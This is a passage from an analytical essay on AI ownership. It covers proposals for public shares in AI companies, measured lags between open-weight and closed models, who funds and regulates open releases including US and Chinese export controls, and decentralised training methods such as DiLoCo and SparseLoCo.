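The difficulty is choosing which shares to include. An account full of Anthropic stock would be of little use if a little-known robotics company earned most of the money. Index funds spread the risk, but they leave out most private companies. Trammell suggests that governments could raise a broad tax, perhaps on consumption, buy shares from willing sellers at market prices, and distribute them. At the price of its November listing, a tenth of Anthropic would cost $150 billion, or roughly $440 for every American.

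Giving everyone an equal share of capital once would not keep ownership equal. In the earlier example, the saver and the spender started with the same amount, but after 50 years the saver had 6.5 times as much. If people could sell their shares, many would sell when they needed money, so governments would have to restrict sales or keep topping up the accounts. Trammell and Patel suggest that some people may need a legal limit on how fast they can spend their capital.

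Companies can give workers shares without any new law. Milanovic notes that employee ownership plans in the United States and Margaret Thatcher's "people's capitalism" in Britain have had small results. He favours tax breaks to encourage employee ownership. Such plans could do little for the wider public if AI companies employed few people. OpenAI made a broader voluntary commitment when it capped investors' profits at 100 times their investment and assigned the rest to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

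Public listings are voluntary too, although the law can make them more attractive. Trammell and Patel would ease the rules for listed companies, or tighten them for private ones, and make it easier for small savers to pool their money in riskier investments. But companies often list late. By the time Anthropic sold shares to the public, it was worth $1.5 trillion, and earlier investors had already received the gains up to that point. If ordinary people's savings became a trivial part of total wealth, companies would have little reason to list.

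Trammell and Patel mention a more radical idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed in 2025 that the leading AI countries merge their frontier projects into a few giant companies, or even one, which would be publicly traded and regulated like utilities. Firms would compete less, but anyone with savings could own part of them.

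## How far open-weight models trail closed ones, and how much they are used

A developer can decide alone to publish a model's weights, whereas spreading ownership through taxes or public funds requires a government. Several developers have already published models close to the frontier. The best open-weight models of 2026 perform about as well as the best closed models of two to ten months earlier, depending on who measures the lag and how.

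### Measuring the lag

The simplest way to measure the lag uses only test scores and release dates. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day a developer published an open model's weights to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score. The lag then grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Nobody had done so by 3 December, when the lag was 93 days.

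Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind closed models when its weights came out on 1 December. The gap had not steadily grown or shrunk across earlier releases. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026.

Epoch AI averaged the gap over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the last date when the best closed model was no better on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted two models as tied if the open one came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples.

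Suppose the best closed model scores 150 in January, 154 in March and 158 in May, and an open model scores 153 in July. Closed models passed 153 in March, so the lag is four months. But if 154 is too close to 153 to count as a real difference, closed models clearly passed 153 only in May, and the lag is two months.

On the real data, Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag was four months with the allowance for ties and six without it. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, closed models take about seven months to gain 8 points, which gives a third estimate of the lag. The widely quoted four months is therefore at the low end of what Epoch's data support.

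In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of about three months since January 2023. That estimate had a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and used a slightly different method, so the two averages don't show that open models are falling behind. The gap varied a lot within that period, and for a while in 2024 Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model.

Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Among open models, the leading Chinese model is now ahead of the leading American one, by about three months according to Raschka.

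### Why the estimates differ

Developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its general ability. A forum study of 17 benchmarks therefore separated public tests from private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. It measured the lag as the time between a closed model first passing a given score, such as 50%, and an open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. For the most recent open models, the lag was roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

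The private figure may be too high. Testers who want to keep questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to material from one of the private benchmarks, which may have raised its scores. Still, Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, so its own averages probably understate the gap.

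The lag also depends on the subject. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability because defenders want to know how long they have before anyone can download a model with dangerous skills. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, models attempted 70 short tasks, five times each, and also tried to break into simulated networks. One network requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's American counterpart, CAISI (2026), assessed general ability as well as hacking. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports its findings on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index in *The Epoch Brief*. The GLM models below come from the Chinese company Z.ai.

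| Tester | Subject | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, via Digital Watch | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Hacking, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | 7 |
| Epoch, via Mantell and Stewart | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

The two governments agree about GLM-5.2's hacking ability. Open models trail closed ones by longer on simulated networks than on short tasks, which suggests that they are weaker at sustained work. AISI is less certain about the network result because it has fewer networks than short tasks to test models on. Some scores in Epoch's cyber index also come from only a few tests.

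The gap between open and closed models may be larger in ordinary office work than on benchmarks. Epoch gave six AI models 11 tasks from its own work, with about the same context a new employee would get. No model was reliably good enough, but the best closed models did well at coding and data analysis, while open ones struggled even with these well-defined tasks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that Kimi K3 could outscore Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks they chose, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work at their research firm, SemiAnalysis. They think this is partly because Anthropic builds better tools around its model.

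Whether the lag is shrinking is disputed. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in 2026. Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. Open models took about 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, and five to six months to match the first models that worked well as agents. But that trend covers just three eras, each with different benchmarks. The forum study found that the gap has grown since early 2025. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended the trend in past results on one index and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date, using a related index from the same testing company.

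All these estimates leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Epoch, for example, lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score. Even models that reach the public may have existed for months before release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later, according to Cloutier and colleagues, who also consider the possibility that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model 114 days before it released Fable 5. If so, and if Mythos was already as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic had that capability 289 days before Amazon published Ergo, rather than the 175 days that Raschka's method gives. Open developers also wait between training and release, but probably not as long, since they seem to spend less time on safety testing. The gap between what closed laboratories own and what everyone can download is therefore probably larger than the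 published figures.

### What a few months are worth

The value of a lead measured in months depends on the speed of progress. METR, a research organisation that tests AI, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months on this measure, and the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks that are 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. The same lag would mean something different at other speeds:

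| Time for task length to double | Closed model's advantage | Open model's task length when the closed one manages 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 1.3 times | 9.1 hours |
| 5.5 months | 1.7 times | 6.9 hours |
| 3 months | 2.8 times | 4.3 hours |

If AI research speeds up, open models could stay the same number of months behind closed ones and still fall further behind in what they can do. A single release can raise the closed record by as much as the whole gap. Mozilla puts the gap on Epoch's index at five points on 1 September, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 raised the closed record from 169 to 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

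Someone with a three-hour task loses little by using an open model. Owners of closed models earn a premium on tasks that only the newest models can do. The price of each new level of performance falls so quickly that open models usually arrive after the most profitable months have passed.

### Who uses open models

Usage data suggest that customers will pay for that premium even when they may not need to. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) summarises a study by Nagle and Daniel Yue of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. From May to September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens there and, at about six times the price of open models, took 96% of the revenue.

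Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* gives average prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and 23 cents for open ones, a ratio of about eight to one. Open models averaged about 90% of the closed models' benchmark performance and usually caught up with a new closed model within 13 weeks, down from 27 weeks a year earlier.

Nagle and Yue estimate that customers worldwide could save $24.8 billion a year, about 70% of what they spend on running AI models, by switching to open models that are cheaper and score at least as well. The estimate deserves some scepticism because they extrapolate it from a marketplace with about 1% of this spending, leave out the cost of switching, and judge quality by benchmarks and user ratings. If open models are further behind on real work than on public tests, some of the customers who seem to be overpaying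 are getting better results for the higher price.

Nagle, who is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, offers other explanations. Companies have built their software around the way one model behaves, they trust well-known suppliers, and some want contractual assurances that open models don't come with. Others wrongly fear that an open model will expose their private data, even if they run it on their own servers.

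Open-weight models reportedly handled 69% of the tokens on OpenRouter in 2026, a reversal from about a year earlier. That may not reflect the wider market. OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to try open models, and many new releases attract a burst of testing. Its data also exclude people who use ChatGPT directly.

A larger share of tokens also doesn't necessarily mean a larger share of revenue. If closed models still cost six times as much as open ones on average, they would account for 73% of revenue with 31% of tokens. The premium has probably narrowed, because the best open model in Mozilla's September comparison cost 60% as much as the closed leader. If open models cost 60% as much on average, the closed share of revenue would be 43%.

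Use of open models also appears to be growing. Cloutier and colleagues report that by August 2026 Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That was twice as many as OpenAI was processing for software developers at the end of March, although OpenAI's volume may have grown between March and August.

Open models can also help people who never use them by limiting what closed developers can charge. Nagle estimates that customers would pay between $350 million and $1.23 billion more if open models disappeared. This estimate is far smaller than the $24.8 billion of possible savings because it reflects how little people used open models in 2025.

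### Free weights still need machines

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes 18 chips. At 16 bits per parameter, it would take 70.

Smaller models need far less. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives GLM-5.2's size as 753 billion parameters, and Epoch AI lists Google's Gemma 4 in a version with 31 billion:

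| Open-weight model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits each | Chips of 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 16 GB | 1 |

A model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and Kimi K3 can take up to a million tokens at once. Since H100s usually come in servers of eight, running it would take at least three servers. They would draw about 30 kilowatts, three times as much as the home server that already needed more solar panels than most roofs can hold. GLM-5.2 would fit on one of these servers, and Gemma 4 on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

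Sharing these machines is much cheaper than owning them alone. GLM-5.2 uses only 40 billion of its parameters for any one token, but all 753 billion have to be in memory because the next token may use different ones. A person working alone would leave expensive chips idle most of the time, while a host with thousands of customers can keep them busy. This is one reason to expect most users of large open models to rent them from a host.

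Open models are often cheap to rent. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both models could solve every time. Competition between hosts that offer the same weights keeps prices close to running costs, but the hosts still have to pay whoever owns the chips.

Households may get similar abilities later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. This is consistent with the arithmetic for Kimi K3, because households would run a newer, smaller model. The finding doesn't mean that households are catching up. If task lengths keep doubling every 5.5 months, a model that is a year behind can manage tasks less than a quarter as long as the frontier can.

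The finding is also more than a year old, and the largest open models have grown since then. Moonshot's largest had about 1 trillion parameters in July 2025 and 2.8 trillion a year later. Home users can't run the best open models or the closed ones on their own computers, so they have to wait until someone trains a small model that is as good.

Open weights disperse secure access more widely than the other three parts of ownership, since a developer can't take back a downloaded copy, even from someone who misuses it. People who rent their machines benefit too, because they can run the same model elsewhere if one host raises its prices or closes their account. Open weights disperse control less widely. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases included the training-data information needed to rebuild the model.

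Users of an open model keep the markup that a closed developer would have charged. The fees for running the model go to hosts and, through them, to the owners of chips and power plants, so open models don't change who owns that hardware. A boom in open models could even make the hyperscalers richer, since people who want to run a free model that needs 18 chips may rent the chips from them.

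## Who pays for open-weight releases, and who could stop them

A developer that publishes a model's weights must still pay to train it, and can't charge for the copies. In 2026, most of the companies releasing open-weight models near the frontier were Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 among the most capable open models.

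Almost all the money for open-weight releases comes from companies and investors that hope for a return. Alibaba pays for Qwen out of its own business and also backs Moonshot, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026). DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-founded. Outside China, Amazon paid for Ergo, and Meta now publishes smaller models such as Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal device. The French developer Mistral relies on private investors, including the lithography company ASML.

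### What the funders get

A free model can help a cloud company sell more computing. A customer with $100 to spend on AI might pay $50 to the developer of a closed model and $50 for computing. If a free model does the same job and the customer spends the whole $100 on computing, a cloud company with a 25% profit margin earns $25 instead of $12.50. The company would then recover the cost of a $100 million training run after 8 million such customers.

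But any other cloud company can host the same weights. If the developer's own cloud attracts only a quarter of the users, 32 million people must adopt the model before it breaks even. Giving models away therefore makes most sense for companies that already sell a large share of the world's chips or computing. Nvidia fits that description best, and it helps pay for open models that others make. State of AI reports that Nvidia backed Reflection AI, which calls itself America's open frontier lab, when the start-up raised $2 billion in October 2025.

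Start-ups without a cloud business have other reasons to release open weights. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but the success of DeepSeek-R1 changed its managers' minds. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Li Zixuan, a Z.ai director, who said that a company can become famous for an open model and still earn money by selling access to it. He added that American customers would not otherwise trust a Chinese company's hosted service.

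Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that fame also helps a start-up attract investors and recruit staff. He adds that Chinese developers have too few chips to serve all their users while training the next model. Once the weights are public, other companies can serve some of those users on their own chips. Cheap open models also make it harder for American companies to charge high prices.

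The Chinese government has its own interest in these releases. Published weights let Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to popular models, and developers around the world improve the models for free. This matters because China has much less compute than the United States. Liang told investors in May that it had only 5% as much, although Epoch AI's estimates from customs data imply about 14%. Cheung and Wang also quote a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too. Singapore's national AI programme has already built a model on Qwen.

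Most of these motives are strongest for a company that is behind. A leader needs fame less and has more revenue to lose. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but sold Qwen 3 Max only as a hosted service. Chinese media reported that Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish everything, while its managers cared more about revenue. Moonshot is an exception, since it published Kimi K3 after the model had topped a leaderboard for front-end coding. Still, it is risky to assume that a developer will keep publishing its best models after it takes a clear lead.

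### Who has influence over open models

Ownership of open models looks dispersed if you count downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traced 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, between June 2020 and August 2025. It counted at most one download per user per day. Old software keeps downloading old models automatically, so the paper's main measures include only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

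Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads of open-weight models. Developers outside the top twenty have since increased their share from 20% to more than half, even when downloads of an adapted model are credited to the developer of the original. Among models created in the year to August 2025, those from Chinese organisations received 17.1% of downloads and those from American organisations 15.8%. Most of the rest went to models from individuals and online communities.

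The ten most downloaded developers of that year contribute about 463 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Each of the others had less than 2.2% of downloads, so together they can add at most about 103. The index is therefore below 570, less than half the figure for ownership of AI chips.

That comparison is somewhat too favorable to open models, because these shares count downloads by uploader rather than by developer. The top uploader, with 16.4%, was lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models for home computers. DeepSeek came second with 9.6%. Longpre and colleagues think DeepSeek and Qwen may be the start of a new consolidation, and their data end before the large Chinese releases of 2026. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use, because a host may download a model once and run it for a million people.

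The models people download have become harder to study and rebuild. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

All these downloads also pass through one company, Hugging Face. Four of the study's nine authors work there, which gave them unusually good data but also a stake in the subject.

### A volunteer project joins a company

Many people who run open models at home depend on llama.cpp, a free program that the engineer Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023. Meta had just released its first LLaMA models, with software written for expensive Nvidia cards. Gerganov stored each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, so a 7-billion-parameter model took up 3.5 gigabytes of ordinary memory instead of 14.

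*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examined the 7,681 batches of code changes that the project accepted up to March 2026. The share made by individual contributors fell from about 65% in the earliest months to about 30% by 2026, as companies and the core team took over more of the work.

The companies that publish models did little to make them run. For at least half of the 69 model families with five or more changes, the model's owner contributed none of them. Chipmakers were much more active. Nvidia's share of changes to the Vulkan code, which is meant to work with any maker's graphics chips, rose from almost nothing to about half. One of Nvidia's additions used a feature that only its own chips have, and another contributor immediately asked for a version that would work on every maker's chips.

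In February 2026 Hugging Face hired Gerganov and his core team. Two technology investors had previously supported the company behind llama.cpp, but it had no clear way to earn money. Hugging Face's own investors include Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel and AMD, although it reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia to avoid a dominant shareholder.

The code is still free, and anyone who dislikes Hugging Face's decisions can copy it and start a rival version. But a rival would need enough skilled people to support 17 kinds of hardware and 104 model families. Lee and colleagues conclude that control has moved towards chipmakers, Hugging Face and the core maintainers. They measured work rather than power, however, and could not identify many contributors' employers. Still, the case suggests that a voluntary association can keep its tools in common and yet become dependent if it has no income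 of its own.

### Does open AI entrench large firms?

Sarah West, Meredith Whittaker and David Gray Widder, a co-author of the llama.cpp study, had earlier argued more broadly that even the most open model does little to spread power while a few firms own the computers needed to train and run it. Free models bring those firms customers, and volunteers improve software that the firms can use without paying. The cloud company in the example above would have both reasons to publish a model.

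The best reply is that without open models, the same firms would own the chips and customers would also have to pay the developers of closed models. Customers of open models can at least change hosts. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers handle about 88% of American companies' use of AI through programming interfaces, although its author works for Reflection and has an interest in the conclusion.

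Widder, West and Whittaker are largely right about who holds title to the hardware and who receives the income from it. But they underrate the importance of secure access. In June 2026, for example, a government order interrupted access for Anthropic's customers.

### The June directive

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

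Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

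Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, describe the order as the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. They note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promised access without borders. They call this a response to the order, but Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so only the timing and the slogan could have been a response.

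They are more convincing on the loss of trust. Governments and companies abroad learned that they could lose access to an American model overnight. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes the policy analyst Saif Khan, who expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open models as a result, "at least on the margin".

Chinese models can create dependence too. An essay in Lawfare compares them with the subsidised telephone equipment that Chinese companies sold abroad twenty years ago. Ethiopia couldn't do without its network, and it needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. A downloaded model is easier to replace than a telephone network, but a country that also buys Chinese chips and cloud services to run it could become similarly dependent.

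### What American law can reach

American law treats published weights more leniently than hosted models. In January 2025 the government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but exempted any model whose weights were already public. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the officials' reasoning that the benefits of letting developers publish "currently outweigh the risks". A new administration withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect, and Cheung and Wang found that nothing had replaced it by August 2026.

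Export law also generally exempts technology that is freely available to the public. A company that publishes its weights may therefore escape a control that would apply if it kept them secret and sold access. Even that control is legally uncertain. A post on the Harvard Law Review's blog raised the question of whether using Fable over the internet counts as an export at all.

A rule requiring a license to publish model weights would face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case, since a training program produces them and people can't read them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but still wants any licensing system to include First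 Amendment protections.

The release of Kimi K3 made these questions urgent. Fedasiuk (2026) says in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that it compressed a year of unresolved debate into a single news cycle. By late July, people in Washington were discussing banning open models from particular countries and labeling models to show where they came from.

Part of the dispute concerns distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers, without needing access to the stronger model's weights. Critics accused Moonshot of building Kimi on stolen material.

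In a letter dated 24 July, more than 25 companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, opposed a ban on open weights (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). OpenAI signed a few days later. According to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, the companies said that distillation is not in itself theft and that narrower legal and commercial rules should deal with any misuse. Several of them sell the chips and cloud services that people use to run open models.

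Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, argues that the main danger is an authoritarian state with very powerful AI. On that view, the danger doesn't depend on whether the state's developers publish their weights, and the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese army, which a ban on open weights would not stop.

If open developers rely heavily on distillation, their progress depends partly on access to closed models. A closed developer can limit that access by banning suspicious accounts or delaying the release of its best models. This would slow the next open release but wouldn't affect the weights already in circulation.

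Governments can also refuse to use a model themselves. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. Such bans reduce a developer's sales but leave private users free to use the model.

### China's two aims

In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, urged the World AI Conference in Shanghai to encourage open source and called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry had recently met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access to their best models, possibly including a ban on publishing them.

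Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance these aims. It could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so officials evidently considered the risks acceptable. Some Chinese scholars want different rules for different levels of capability. Chen Bing of Nankai University would let developers release ordinary models after filing with a regulator, require a security assessment and export controls for frontier models, and keep the most sensitive technology closed.

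On 16 October the Chinese government proposed draft rules that would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict 26 more, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 concern AI, including top-ranked models and advanced agents.

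AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls cover deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The controls would not apply to technology already public, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The June directive in the United States did nearly the opposite, cutting off a hosted service while published weights could still circulate freely.

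*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October by CNAS, a Washington think-tank, treats the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) takes it as a signal that Beijing could stop the releases, not that it is doing so now. Moonshot's release of the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights 19 days after the draft appeared fits the second reading better. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

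### What a government can still stop after release

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish, and that export controls then work only at the right chokepoints. The table compares a government's options for a closed model and for one whose weights are already public:

| What a government might target | Closed model | Published open-weight model |
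|---|---|---|
| Copies on users' own machines | Users have none | It can't recall them |
| The developer's hosted service | It can shut this down within hours | It can do the same, but users can switch hosts |
| Websites that offer the weights | None exist | It can block those under its jurisdiction, but copies remain elsewhere |
| Use by businesses and public bodies | It can ban this | It can ban this, but can't easily detect offline use |
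| Chips needed to run the model | It can restrict sales | It can restrict sales |
| The next version | It can block release | It can block release |

Larger open models are easier to control. A government would struggle to find everyone running a small model on a laptop, but most users of Kimi K3 have to rent chips from a host, and officials could pressure a few dozen hosts. A Z.ai engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights poses little threat to China's security, partly because hardly anyone has enough hardware to run the largest models on a dangerous scale.

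Blocking the next version would eventually matter more than anything a government did to existing copies. By Mozilla's figures, closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones. If all open releases stopped and closed models kept improving at the same pace, after a year they could handle tasks about eight times as long.

No single government could stop all open-weight releases. If only China stopped its developers' releases, users would have to fall back on American and European models, and the best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one. The gap might then widen, because companies such as Amazon would have less reason to release strong open-weight models without Chinese ones to compete with.

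## Experiments in training models on pooled computers

Anyone who wants a new open-weight model usually has to wait for a company to publish one. *A Third Path*, an essay by Pluralis Research, a start-up that hopes to change this, argues that outsiders can't help develop the next version and would need millions of dollars to train a rival. In pooled training, many owners link their computers over the internet to train one model together, which would let outsiders share that cost. The largest such run so far produced Covenant-72B, a language model that Covenant AI announced in March 2026.

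### Why slow connections matter

Each training step uses one batch of text to compute a small change to every parameter. When many chips train one model, they have to combine their changes, or they would end up with different models. In a data centre they do this after every step, over links that carry hundreds of gigabits a second, roughly a thousand times faster than internet connections.

Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, one full set of changes comes to 2.3 trillion bits, which takes nearly six hours to upload at 110 megabits a second. Uploading a full set after each of the run's roughly 186,000 steps would have taken each participant 125 years. Most homes would need even longer, since a typical home upload speed is about 60 megabits a second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

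### Fewer and smaller exchanges

DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, makes the exchanges less frequent. Each participant keeps a complete copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps on a different share of the text. The participants then combine their changes and start the next round from the same point. If a parameter starts at 1.00 and three participants move it to 1.06, 1.02 and 1.04, the simplest version averages the changes, and all three begin the next round at 1.04. The copies diverge between exchanges, so the result differs slightly from that of ordinary training. In the original experiments, however, participants could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

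Covenant AI's method, SparseLoCo, also makes each exchange smaller. It divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Each change takes 2 bits for its rough size and 12 bits for its position. A block therefore needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction.

Each participant keeps a record of the changes it leaves out and adds 95% of that record to its changes in the next round. If a parameter needs the same small change every round, its accumulated change grows until the parameter is among the 64.

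Covenant-72B's participants took 30 steps between exchanges. Together, the two methods turn an impossible upload into a manageable one:

| What each participant sends | Number of exchanges | Size of each | Total upload time at 110 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change, after every step | 186,000 | 291 GB | 125 years |
| Every change, after every 30 steps | 6,190 | 291 GB | 4 years |
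| The largest changes, after every 30 steps | 6,190 | 2 GB | 10 days |

Lidin and colleagues report that participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then lost an average of 70 seconds to communication, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time. They give this figure for connections limited to 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. These numbers are inconsistent, because at those speeds uploading a 2-gigabyte update takes 145 seconds and downloading the updates of 19 other participants takes about ten minutes. The real connections were probably several times faster, as data-centre connections usually are.

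### Splitting the model itself

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo require each participant to hold the whole model in memory. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the software also stores running averages of past changes. Covenant-72B therefore took about 1.2 terabytes, so each participant needed a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips.

The alternative is to give each machine only a few of the model's layers. The first machine processes a piece of text and passes its intermediate results to the second, and so on. Corrections then pass back through the machines in reverse order. One graphics card can be enough to take part, but the machines have to communicate during every training step.

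Pluralis Research used this approach for Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters split into seven stages. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) calculate that the intermediate results for one piece of text would normally total 671 megabits and take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. They built the model so that each stage sends about 50 numbers per token instead of 5,120, which cuts the delay to about 0.03 seconds. This design somewhat limits what the model can represent, but the next stage receives the results in full.

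Splitting a model across computers becomes more practical as models grow. If a model's layers become twice as wide, the computers send twice as much data but do four times as much calculation, so they spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and receiving scores, is easier to run on pooled computers. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which machines can do separately, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2. But INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a finished model published by Alibaba, so the project still depended on a company's open weights.

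### What Covenant-72B achieved

At least 70 participants helped train Covenant-72B, with an average of 16.9 per round and never more than 20. They could join without approval and earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network. Because some might cheat, a program called a validator tested a sample of their updates. It measured how much each update improved the model's predictions on the text assigned to that participant and on other text. If the improvement was greater on the other text, the participant had probably copied someone else's work, so they received a negative score.

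The model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Covenant AI's progress report, *Checkpoint-One*, explains that this is an estimate because participants sent in only their changes to the model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the changes. With 72.7 billion parameters, the total is 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

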